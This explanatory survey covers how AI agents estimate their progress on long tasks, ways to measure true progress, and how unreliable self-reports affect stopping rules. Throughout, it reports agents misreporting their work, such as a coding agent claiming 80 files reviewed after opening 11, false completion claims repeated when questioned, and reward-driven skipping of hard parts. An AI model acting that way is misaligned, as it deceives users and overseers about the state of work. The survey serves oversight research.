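# AI agents' estimates of their own progress, and how people could use them to decide what to check

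## What it means for an agent to know how far along it is

AI agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line to carry out jobs with many steps. They can now work for hours unsupervised, and the person who assigned the job often learns what happened only from the agent's final report. It therefore matters whether an agent can judge how much of a job it has finished and which parts it has left out.

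Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told Fortune in July 2026 about a user who gave 80 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). Claude Code reported all 80 files done and supplied a full write-up, but the user found that it had opened only 11. This second-hand account illustrates the problem, but the article doesn't name the user or include a record of the run, and the case can't show how common the problem is. Controlled tests are a better guide to that. In the tests described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), agents left at least one file untouched in about two thirds of 1,140 review runs.

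### Agents, harnesses, runs and rewards

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called a harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. On each turn, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

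Developers can end an agent's loop by writing a stopping rule into the harness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) points out that they must write a new rule for every task, and that many harnesses instead let the model's signals about its own progress help decide when to stop.

A run is one attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript, the complete record of messages, tool calls and results, from its outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

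The model may not see the whole transcript, because long jobs often exceed its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one call. A harness can respond by dropping old tool results or by replacing earlier history with a summary, which developers call compaction. The full log may still be stored, but the model works from the shortened version. If a summary reads "reviewed the billing files" when the agent had opened only three of nine, the model has nothing in its context to correct the mistake and may overestimate its progress. A filling context window can also change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's post on harness design for long-running applications describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, began wrapping up work too soon as it neared what it took to be its limit. Its successor, Opus 4.5, largely did not do this.

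Part of these models' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a test program, a person or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. This strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. If the grader reads the final report and can't easily inspect the work, a report that only looks complete may score as well as a finished job.

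Ryan Greenblatt suspects that something like this has happened. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, he describes agents that stop early on large jobs, claim to have finished, and tend to skip the parts that are harder to do and to check. He tentatively guesses that, on hard-to-check tasks, training rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where failure would be obvious and not mentioning it. His account rests mostly on his own use of two Claude models on unusually difficult work. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, gave Nolan a different explanation. He said that human graders preferred long answers, that developers then pushed models to be brief to save money, and that a model pushed too far does less than its instructions require without saying so. Neither explanation is backed by an experiment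 that isolates the cause.

### Five meanings of progress

"How far along are you?" is an ambiguous question, and an agent can answer one version of it correctly while getting another badly wrong.

Someone asking an agent about its progress may want to know what stage the work has reached. Wang and colleagues divide a customer-service task into four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remaining, and nothing remaining. Stages are easy to define, but they measure progress only coarsely. An agent fixing 80 files is in the "something changed but work remaining" stage from the first fix until the last. An agent can also report the wrong stage and still complete its task. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved its task even though, in both of its reports along the way, it gave its stage as "ready to act", which it had already left.

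When people ask how far along a job is, they more often mean the share of its parts that are finished. In Russell's example that share is at most 11 out of 80 files, or about 14%, because only 11 had been opened, and opening a file is just the first step towards flagging and fixing what is wrong with it. The share also depends on how the files are weighted. If those 11 files had contained half of all the code, a share weighted by effort could have been as high as 50%.

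Estimating the time and effort remaining is a separate problem. It is hard for models because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) puts it, a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The models in that study misjudged durations in multi-step work by a factor of 5 to 10. A harness can supply a clock, but an agent that uses all its time has not necessarily spent it working. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for set periods, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept to them closely. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

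The direction of the error also varies. Agents in *AgentTime* mostly forecast longer runtimes than they needed, whereas *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents underestimated their remaining budget, in tokens or in resources such as money, more often than they overestimated it. The two studies used different models, tasks and units, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume one general bias.

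Lin and colleagues define the remaining cost at turn *k* as *R_k = C_T − C_k*, the total cost of the run minus the cost so far. This is what the run will still consume, which equals what the job still needs only if the agent finishes it. Suppose Claude Code, at its tenth file, had forecast that it would open one more and then write up. The forecast would have been accurate about the run but badly wrong about how much of the job was left. *BAGEN* avoids this problem by scoring its cost ranges only on runs that end in success, and anyone who uses the measure for unfinished work would need a similar safeguard.

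An agent can also estimate its chance of eventual success, which is different from how much of the work is done. A job that is 95% finished will still fail if the last step needs a password nobody has, while one that is 10% finished may be almost certain to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked separate agents, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, to estimate this probability at several points in programming tasks. For one repair that failed, the estimates were 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% once the patch was complete. A reviewing agent told to look for bugs still gave 85%.

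Declaring a job done differs from all of these because it is an act with consequences. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) lists the usual stopping signals, such as a model outputting "DONE" or a checklist marked "APPROVED", and observes that they are easy to produce and weakly grounded in evidence. In a telecom task from Wang and colleagues, a customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, but the task required at least 200. The model called the "done" function anyway, and the harness ended the run.

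An agent can correctly judge which stage it has reached and still wrongly decide to stop. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on the model Qwen3.7-max, that had a whole research project to carry out. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it announced that it had completed "Stage A (Ideation)" and was ready for further instructions. It had a hypothesis but had written no experiment code, and it scored zero.

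Russell's example comes apart in the same way. If one divides that job into reading, fixing and reporting, the answers at the moment the user received the write-up look like this:

| Meaning of progress | True answer | Answer implied by the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Reporting | Reporting |
| Share of files finished | At most 11 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Effort the job still needs | At least 69 files | None |
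| Chance that the job succeeds | Nil, unless work resumes | Certain |
| Whether to stop | No | Yes |

The agent had reached the reporting stage, so a progress bar that tracked only stages would have been full, and accurate by that measure.

Some evidence suggests that the abilities behind these answers differ too. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, *BAGEN* found that Claude Opus 4.7 was best at completing tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether a task was still feasible, and GPT-5.2 Instant was best at giving a range that contained the remaining cost. With only five models, the ranking may not be reliable, but it is a reason not to treat a high success rate as proof of good self-assessment.

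### Why the missing parts matter more than the percentage

Suppose an agent correctly reports that it has finished 95% of 80 files, but the person checking the work doesn't know which four are unfinished. With a correct list of those four, she would only need to open them. If she instead inspects files in random order, she should expect to open about 65 before she has found all four (for *k* unfinished parts among *n*, the expected number is *k(n + 1)/(k + 1)*).

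A reader can also calculate the percentage from the list. If the agent gives each file *i* a probability *p_i* of being finished, the expected share finished is the average of the *p_i*, or a weighted average if some files are more work than others. The average doesn't show which files are likely to be unfinished. A claim that file 37 is unfinished is also easier to refute than a claim that the work is 95% done, because the reader only has to check one file instead of all of them. If Greenblatt is right that agents tend to skip the harder parts, the missing 5% may be the part the user cared about most.

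### Calibration and discrimination

A list of probabilities can be good or bad in two ways, and the difference decides what a checker can do with it.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent assigns each of twenty files an 80% probability of being finished, and sixteen are finished, it is well calibrated on those files. If only five are finished, it is overconfident.

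Discrimination is the ability to give finished parts higher scores than unfinished ones. An agent that gives 70% to a finished file and 40% to an unfinished one has ordered them correctly, even if the percentages are inaccurate. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen finished part scores higher than a randomly chosen unfinished one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

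An agent's estimates can be well calibrated without ranking finished files above unfinished ones, and the reverse is also possible. If the 11 opened files in Russell's example count as finished, an agent that gives each of the 80 files a 14% chance of being finished is almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its estimates don't help anyone choose which file to open. An agent that gives those 11 files 99% and the other 69 files 90% implies that about 91% of the job is finished, when only about 14% is. Its AUROC is still 1.0, and a checker who started from the lowest scores would find every unfinished file before opening a finished one.

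For directing checks, discrimination is therefore more valuable than calibration, and probably harder to add afterwards. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex review completed patches, the agents predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Fitting a simple curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But a correction that keeps scores in the same order cannot improve the AUROC, which measures discrimination and was 0.58, with a confidence interval that included chance. These scores were for whole tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to parts of tasks.

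### Two questions

In this sense, an agent "knows" how far along it is if its estimates match its true progress over many runs, including runs unlike those it trained on. Using the word this way requires no claim about awareness.

Whether agents can learn to estimate their progress depends largely on why their estimates are wrong now. An agent may lack the information it needs, because compaction removed it or because there was no clock, and then a better record could help more than training. Or the agent may have the information but leave it out of its report. Greenblatt finds that when he asks an agent directly whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers at once that it did not. The agent seems able to work this out but doesn't volunteer it, and rewarding accurate estimates might correct that. The same reward could also teach an agent to predict what its grader will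 accept, so a fair test has to judge the work independently of what the agent says about it.

People could use such estimates to reject an early "done", send an agent back to the parts it skipped, or focus their limited checking time where gaps are most likely. But an estimate is worth using only if it adds something to evidence that is easier to get. In the 80-file case, a short script that counted opened files would have exposed the false report without asking the agent anything. The agent's own judgement is more useful for questions that such a count can't settle, such as whether it found all the problems in the 11 files it did open.

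## Listing the parts of a task and measuring true progress

To test a progress estimate, researchers must compare it with true progress, which they have to establish without taking the agent's word for anything. They need a list of the task's parts, a weight for each part and a way to judge which parts are finished. True progress is the finished weight divided by the total weight:

*P = Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i*

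Here *w_i* is the weight of part *i*, and *f_i* is 1 if that part is finished and 0 if it isn't. The formula gives the share of parts finished if every weight is 1, or the share of effort finished if the weights are hours of work.

Suppose an agent has finished seven of a job's ten parts. Those seven needed one hour each, and the remaining three need three hours each. Progress is 7/10, or 70%, by count, but only 7/16, or 44%, by effort. The hours assigned to each part should not depend on the run being measured. If testers used the time the agent spent, a small part on which it got stuck would count as a large share of the job. A person's estimates, made before the run starts, avoid this problem, although they may be rough.

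### Why progress can fall while work continues

Suppose the agent now discovers two more parts that need two hours each, which raises the total from 16 hours to 20. Its progress falls to 58% by count and 35% by effort, although it hasn't undone anything.

| Moment | By count | By effort |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten listed parts finished | 7/10 = 70% | 7/16 = 44% |
| Two more parts discovered | 7/12 = 58% | 7/20 = 35% |
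| One of the new parts finished | 8/12 = 67% | 9/20 = 45% |

A user who checked before the discovery and again after the next two hours of work would see progress rise only from 44% to 45%, and might think the agent had stalled. Cancelling a part has the opposite effect. If she had dropped one of the three-hour parts from the original list, progress by effort would have jumped from 44% to 54% without the agent doing any more work.

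Progress can also fall because a later change breaks something that used to work, or because the agent has to switch plans. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) gives an example of the second case for an older type of agent, which chooses among plans that a programmer wrote in advance (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). The software calculates progress by dividing the agent's position on its current path by the path's length. An agent at the third of four positions is 75% finished. If its action there fails and it switches to a longer plan, it may be at the second of five positions, or 40%. This method works because the software can list every possible path before the agent starts, but no such list exists for a language model that makes up its plan as it goes.

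When nobody can list all the parts at the start, testers should keep dated versions of the list and decide in advance which one they will score against. In the example, progress before the discovery was 44% on the list at the time, but 35% on the longer list. Scoring against the earlier list tests whether the agent keeps track of known work, while scoring against the longer one also tests the harder skill of foreseeing work that nobody has listed yet. For a user, "7 hours done, 13 known to remain" is more informative than a percentage that has just dropped.

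Developers can also list the large pieces first and fill in the details later. Anthropic's post on harness design describes a planner agent that expanded a one-sentence request for a video game maker into 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, the agent writing the code and a separate evaluator agent agreed on the criteria for calling that piece done. The third round had 27 criteria. With such a list, a tester can measure progress closely within the current round but only roughly across the whole job.

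Someone still has to compare the list with the original request, because an agent that sets its own scope can truthfully report finishing 100% of a smaller job. In Anthropic's experiments, the coding agent without the planner started building before it had specified the work and produced an application with fewer features.

### Judging which parts are finished

The most direct way to measure true progress on a software task is to run acceptance checks on intermediate states. The tester saves a copy of the work at each checkpoint and runs the checks on the copies afterwards, so that testing doesn't disturb the run. It is best to hide the checks from the agent, which could otherwise write code that passes them without doing the job. Developers also use such checks as training rewards, which is another reason to keep some back for testing.

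The checks may be wrong, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks that the company had previously recommended, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions and would understate progress. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so they let incomplete work pass and would overstate progress. Tests can also understate progress while work is unfinished. An agent partway through reorganising a program may have code that doesn't start, in which case every test fails and measured progress is zero, even if most of the work is done.

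When a task changes something outside the agent, such as a booking or an account setting, the tester can read the result from the database. If nobody saved a copy at the checkpoint, the tester can replay the recorded actions in a fresh environment up to that moment, as Wang and colleagues did to derive their stage labels. But replay needs an environment that responds the same way each time, which a live website may not. Replay also can't detect work that changes nothing, such as reading a file and correctly finding no fault in it. And a result that looks right may not work. In a game that a single agent built for Anthropic's post, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls.

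Searching the run's record reveals some of the work that leaves no trace in the environment. Smyth and colleagues used the record to find files that agents never touched. The search has to count distinct items, because an agent may return to the same file many times. *Push Your Agent* (2026) describes a method for tasks with a target number of items. An external program checks each item the agent submits, counts only distinct valid ones, and keeps that total separate from the number the agent reports. A file's absence from the record is good evidence that the agent didn't review it, provided the search also covers commands that process many files at once. The agent may have reviewed a file carelessly even if the file does appear.

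People can judge what none of these methods can settle, but this takes a lot of their time. Checking ten parts at five checkpoints takes 50 judgements per run, or 100 if a second person checks the first. OpenAI had five engineers examine each task that its first automated filter had flagged, and asked them to form a view before they read the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for a process in which software agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision. Much of the difference came from tests that covered too little, which suggests that automated review can miss inadequate tests that make unfinished work look finished.

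A sensible approach would be to use the record to rule parts out, run acceptance checks on any part whose function can be tested, and have people judge only a sample of the rest.

### What a simple tracker assumes

Some agent software already displays a progress figure. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe an open-source framework for running agents on small language models. Its tracker adds up the weight of finished work, counts work in progress as half done, and divides by the weight of everything on its list:

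*progress = (finished weight + 0.5 × running weight) / total weight*

Each subtask has a weight of 1 and each tool call a weight of 0.1. To predict the time left, the tracker assumes that the agent will continue at its average speed so far, which amounts to:

*time left = time elapsed × (1 − progress) / progress*

Below 10% progress it marks the finishing time as unknown, because the estimate would be unreliable.

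Seven hours into the original ten-part job, with no subtask running and tool calls left out, the tracker gives 70%. Because it treats all subtasks as equal in size, it predicts another three hours, but the remaining parts need nine.

Tool calls can distort the figure too. If the tracker adds each call to its list only when the agent makes it, each completed call adds the same amount to the finished weight and to the total, so an agent that keeps retrying the same failed search would appear to advance. A hundred completed calls would raise the figure from 7/10 to 17/20, or 85%, even if the agent hadn't finished another subtask.

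In Srivastava and colleagues' framework, the model that powers the agent also divides the task into subtasks, so the total leaves out any part the model overlooks. The formula also relies on the software's "completed" status for each subtask and doesn't separately check whether the work is acceptable. The result measures how far the agent has got through its own plan, which can differ a good deal from true progress.

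*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a system that takes carbon emissions into account when it runs agents, relaxes some of these assumptions. A small language model estimates a duration for each phase of the work, so that long phases count for more. During the run, the system compares completed phases, tool calls and recent messages with the plan and adjusts its estimate of the remaining time to the observed speed. But it still measures the fraction of *planned* work, so it depends on the plan being complete.

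### Keeping the list outside the model

If the list exists only in the agent's context, compaction can shorten it and the agent can misread it. Separate software can instead hold the list and change an entry only when there is evidence for the change. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested several ways of connecting such a list to an agent.

The software marks each step of a project as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. It marks a step as done only when it receives a valid receipt, which must carry the right code for the step and the number of the current request. The agent's claim to have finished has no effect. In the main experiment, a simulated user worked through a procurement project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one and mentioning finished ones again. An agent succeeded only if it carried out every required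 step exactly once and nothing else.

With ten steps and the model Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning before each reply, the success rates were:

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist, updated every turn | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, based on the recorded state | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus software that refused invalid actions | 98% |

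The checklist result matters for progress estimates because it shows that an agent can read an accurate list and still act as if a finished step were unfinished. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps narrowed, with success rates of 80% with the conversation alone and 95% with refusals. An agent that kept its own unverified list succeeded 70% of the time, more often than one that read the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a list may guide a model more strongly than reading one. Letting an agent keep notes may help it work, even if testers need a separate list to judge it.

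The study measured whether agents carried out the right steps and did not ask them to estimate their progress. But a tester could calculate true progress from this kind of record by dividing the weight of the "done" steps by the weight of all steps that the user hasn't cancelled. The reliability of the result depends on the receipts. In the main experiment, a receipt was only a correctly coded line in the agent's reply, and the agent did no real work. In a second version, a tool wrote the request number into a workspace, which is closer to what a real job needs. Even so, a receipt shows only that a step ran, not how well it was done.

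An external record can also be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added about two errors per project to the record, success with refusals fell from 98% to 41%. When another model reworded the user's requests, the software still matched them to the right step about 98% of the time. But success fell from 100% to 78% on the projects they compared, because a single mismatch can make a whole project fail.

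The agent's account can also differ from the record. In 70 of 86 cases where the software refused a smaller model's action, the agent's reply read as though it had completed the work. When the test was repeated with the agent notified of each refusal within the same turn, this did not happen in any of the 89 refusals.

### Work that passes its tests and still needs repair

A list of a task's parts may leave out things that its author took for granted. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed 15 code contributions by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The tasks came from two large open-source projects, whose developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do them. Four contributions passed all the developers' tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

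The reviewers estimated that the four that passed the developers' tests would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original work took. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. The average repair time for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. The two groups were therefore much closer in the amount of work left than they were by the tests, which would put them at 100% and 0% finished.

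These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the original developers. Both projects also have high standards for documentation and testing. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 26 minutes shouldn't be taken as typical of agents in late 2026. Whichever model is used, an agent that leaves out documentation can still score 100% if documentation isn't on the list.

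### When experts disagree about what is finished

Adding "acceptable to the project" to the list would cover such omissions, but someone would then have to decide what is acceptable. In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 contributions from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

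To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human contributions that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Some of the rejections may be due to the setup, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. METR also takes the rejections as a sign that the final part of getting work accepted is partly subjective.

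This affects how one judges an agent's calibration. The projects had accepted all 47 contributions, yet an agent that called them all finished would look overconfident by 32 percentage points against the maintainers' decisions, and by only about 10 against their ratings. A single reviewer's yes or no is therefore a poor standard for this kind of work. It would be better to collect ratings from several people, publish how much they differ, and score the parts they disagree on separately from those on which everyone agrees.

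Written criteria can reduce the disagreement. For website design, Anthropic's post replaced the question of whether a page is beautiful with four criteria: coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. An evaluator agent then scored each version, using sample scores that reflected the author's taste. The author still sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. In one run, the agent had produced a polished page for a fictional art museum by the ninth round, then discarded it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. A tester could score each version against the criteria, but there is no good answer to how far along the agent was at round nine, because nobody had yet thought of the gallery.

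## Asking an agent for its progress while it works

A tester who has a list of a task's parts and a way to judge them can ask an agent at any point in a run how far it has got, then compare the answer with its actual progress. Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, tried an early version of this with an agent that operated apps on an emulated Android phone. At every step the agent, which ran on Google's PaLM 2 model, summarised what it had done since the start and judged whether the task was complete. On 40 tasks, human annotators rated 87.4% of the summaries and 97.3% of the completion judgements as correct. An agent that always answered "not done" would also have scored high on the second measure, because a task is unfinished at almost every step. The estimates did seem to help the agent, since agents that used them to choose their next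 action completed up to 1.6 times as many tasks as agents that didn't.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a stricter test that derived the true answer from the state of the environment and scored each stage of the task separately. They found that most models' reports were accurate at some stages and inaccurate at others.

### Reports during a customer-service task

The researchers used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a phone that can't send picture messages. They added one rule to the agent's instructions, requiring it to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of the four stages described earlier (gathering information, ready to act, changed but unfinished, or complete).

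The true stage was determined from a replay, which couldn't show whether an agent was still gathering information or ready to act. Either tag was therefore accepted until the agent changed something, which makes the test easier before the first change than after it.

Eleven models worked through all 114 telecom tasks. Seven of them included the tag in at least 93% of the messages that required it. The other four (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.8-Max) included it in about 10% at most, so there was little to learn about their accuracy. Among the models that did report, four generations from OpenAI show how much the stage matters:

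| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The last two rows give the scores after the researchers removed a formatting wrapper. GPT-6 Astra had put every reply inside JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, so the original scoring program rejected all of its tags and scored it 0% correct at every stage. An equally strict harness would get no usable reports from Astra, the model with the best mid-task answers.

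GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 mostly understated their progress. Across the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags were for a stage before the first action, and the rest were for a completed task. A progress bar built on these reports would usually lag behind the work. Premature reports of completion are less common but more dangerous, because a harness may end the run in response.

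Accuracy also fell as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right tag 30.5% of the time in the first fifth of the mid-task period and 5.1% in the last fifth. Errors were spread unevenly across runs. Every mid-task report was wrong in 64 of the 95 GPT-5.5 runs that had at least two such reports. This happened in 41 of 48 runs on picture-messaging problems, which involve several faults at once, but in only 6 of 16 runs on service problems.

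One possible explanation is that an agent that has repaired one fault and is about to repair the next calls itself "ready to act" because that sensibly describes its next move, even though the instructions reserve the tag for agents that have changed nothing. Another is that the agent may lose track of what it has already changed. The tags alone don't show which explanation is right, and only the second would mean that the agent doesn't know how far along it is.

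Astra's errors at the end are similarly ambiguous. It gave the wrong answer at 70 of its 135 checkpoints after completion. Of those errors, 18 came after it had correctly handed the customer to a human, and 42 came before the customer had said anything to suggest the problem was solved. Astra may have been applying a stricter standard of "complete" than the benchmark's, as a careful support worker might. However, Wang and colleagues identified the customers' confirmations by searching for keywords, and they don't claim that caution caused the errors.

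The pattern can also vary between tests of the same model. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Astra, answering correctly 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% after completion, but in the researchers' second test it was right 98.8% of the time after completion. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, but reasoning may not fix the problem. Grok 4.6, which always reasons, still fell from 96.4% correct before acting to between 46% and 58% mid-task.

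### When the agent skips the report

On τ²-bench, the agent largely decides when its progress is measured, because only its messages to the customer count. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second test, StageIF, in which they choose when to measure it. StageIF has 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. They wrote the conversation up to each checkpoint in advance, including the agent's earlier messages, and fixed the correct answer before the model replied. Each scenario has four checkpoints that require a report, one for each stage, and a fifth at which the agent should call a tool without reporting.

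Suppose a user wants to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but hasn't notified anyone. It should now tell the user so and add the tag for unfinished work. StageIF separates four ways of failing to do this:

- The agent sends the notifications instead of reporting.
- It writes to the user but leaves out the tag.
- It writes the tag in the wrong format.
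- It writes a readable tag that names the wrong stage.

Six of the seven models in the main experiment reported their progress significantly less reliably before the end of the task than at the end, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose 4-point gap could be due to chance, although it had done very badly mid-task on τ²-bench. Qwen3.5-122B was right at 84% of the checkpoints where it was waiting for information and 66% of those at the end, but at none where it was ready to act or had finished only the first step. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times, so the results are precise for these 12 scripts but less certain for other tasks. The gap was also significant in seven of nine models on an English translation of the Chinese scenarios, and in seven of nine on a separate set of IT-helpdesk tasks.

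The failures themselves were different from those on τ²-bench. Wrong stages accounted for at most 14% of replies just after the first action and less than 2% elsewhere. Missing reports and tool calls did most of the damage. In a later batch, the researchers also tried adding a reminder about the tag immediately before the model's reply. At the two checkpoints where the agent was ready to act or had finished one step, the replies divided as follows:

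| Outcome | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tool instead of reporting | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Left out the report | 25.4% | 16.6% |
| Wrote it in the wrong format | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Reported the correct stage | 11.4% | 14.0% |

That leaves only about 4% or 5% for reports that named the wrong stage.

Much of the contrast with τ²-bench comes from how the two tests select checkpoints. On τ²-bench, a turn on which the agent calls a tool isn't a checkpoint, and the researchers' analysis of wrong answers excludes the four models that usually omitted the tag. StageIF counts both tool-call turns and turns without the tag as failures.

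They are failures to communicate, and they don't necessarily mean that the agent is mistaken about its progress. For example, an agent that sends the notifications without reporting has found the unfinished part and done it. That is still a problem for a user who wants an accurate picture of the work, but practice at estimating progress wouldn't fix it. A tool call is a more serious mistake when the agent is ready to act, because the instructions require it to wait for the user's confirmation.

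Asking agents for reports can make them less likely to speak to the user when they should. Even without the reporting rule, two of nine models called a tool at almost half of the checkpoints where they should have spoken to the user. With the rule, these two models spoke 10 and 16 percentage points less often. Six of the other seven models showed no clear change.

### Hints, reminders and direct questions

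To test whether agents failed on StageIF because they didn't know the stage, Wang and colleagues put the true stage into the conversation, so that the agent only had to copy it into its tag. This barely changed the results. For the six models with a significant gap, the upper end of the confidence interval for the hint's effect was at most a sixth of the gap. The hint couldn't help much because the agents mostly weren't writing the reports where they would have used it. The researchers didn't try the hint on τ²-bench, where it would have been more informative because wrong tags were the main problem.

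The reminder reduced missing reports but had almost no effect on tool calls. Its largest overall gain for any model was 9.3 points. The researchers could confirm that switching on step-by-step reasoning worked in four models. In those models, the change in accuracy before the end of the task ranged from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 7.5.

When nine models had to add a marker only once, to the final reply, they complied 99% of the time on average. When they had to report at each stage, compliance fell to 57% for a tag and 44% for an ordinary sentence such as "The task is still in progress". The models can therefore produce a tag, but they often fail to report during the work, and letting them use plain language doesn't solve this.

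The researchers got a much larger effect than any of these by taking away the tool needed for the second step and adding a note that another system would handle that step. They made this change at the checkpoint after the first step. The share of replies that claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, even though the task was no closer to being finished.

Some of those agents may have meant that nothing remained for *them* to do, which was true. The experiment changed the tool and the responsibility together, so the rise can't be attributed to either one. A follow-up with eight models made each change separately, and each increased false claims of completion. Removing the tool also made agents report more often, and some of the additional reports were correct. Developers who divide a job among several agents often create similar conditions. Asking "Which parts of the user's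 request are still unfinished?" would be safer than asking "Are you done?"

The researchers also took 1,677 replies in which three models had written something useful but omitted the tag, and prompted the model to continue its reply. This recovered the correct tag in 45% of cases. Asking a separate question about the current stage produced correct answers in 98% of a larger set of 2,654 requests. But the true stage was "still gathering information" in every one of those requests, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models will answer when asked directly than that they can tell one stage from another.

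When agents that had wrongly claimed to be finished were asked the same question, they repeated the claim in all 820 cases. Even with the earlier claim deleted from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. A harness can often get a missing report by asking for it, but it needs other evidence to catch a false one.

Even an agent that passed all these tests would have reported only a stage, not a percentage or a list of missing parts, so a person deciding what to check wouldn't know where to start. These results don't show how well the same models would do if asked for such a list.

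### When the report decides whether to stop

Inaccurate reports matter more when software acts on them. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them, a signal from the model determines whether the run continues. They chose the frameworks by hand, so the proportion may differ among other frameworks. The signal is often a reply without a tool call. OpenHands, an open-source system, marks the run as finished when it receives such a reply, even though it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. In a system like this, an agent that pauses to write an honest progress report could end its own run.

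To test how much such rules matter, the researchers ran eight models on 12 tasks, six times each, with software that checked every action. In one setup, the agent had to include a stage tag in its replies to the user, and the harness ended the session if the agent omitted the tag or used it to report that the task was complete. In the other, the agent used no tags, and the harness returned the conversation to the simulated user whenever the agent replied without calling a tool. Agents completed 40.8% of the tasks with tags and 53.8% without, a difference of 13 points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

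Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs with tags, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%, so the gap doesn't show how much harm inaccurate progress reports do. The tagged version also had extra instructions, which may have affected the work in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. A single model, Qwen3.5-35B, accounts for more than half of the gap. It completed 2 of its 72 runs with tags and 51 without them, and leaving it out shrinks the gap to about 5 points. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, did 25 points better with tags.

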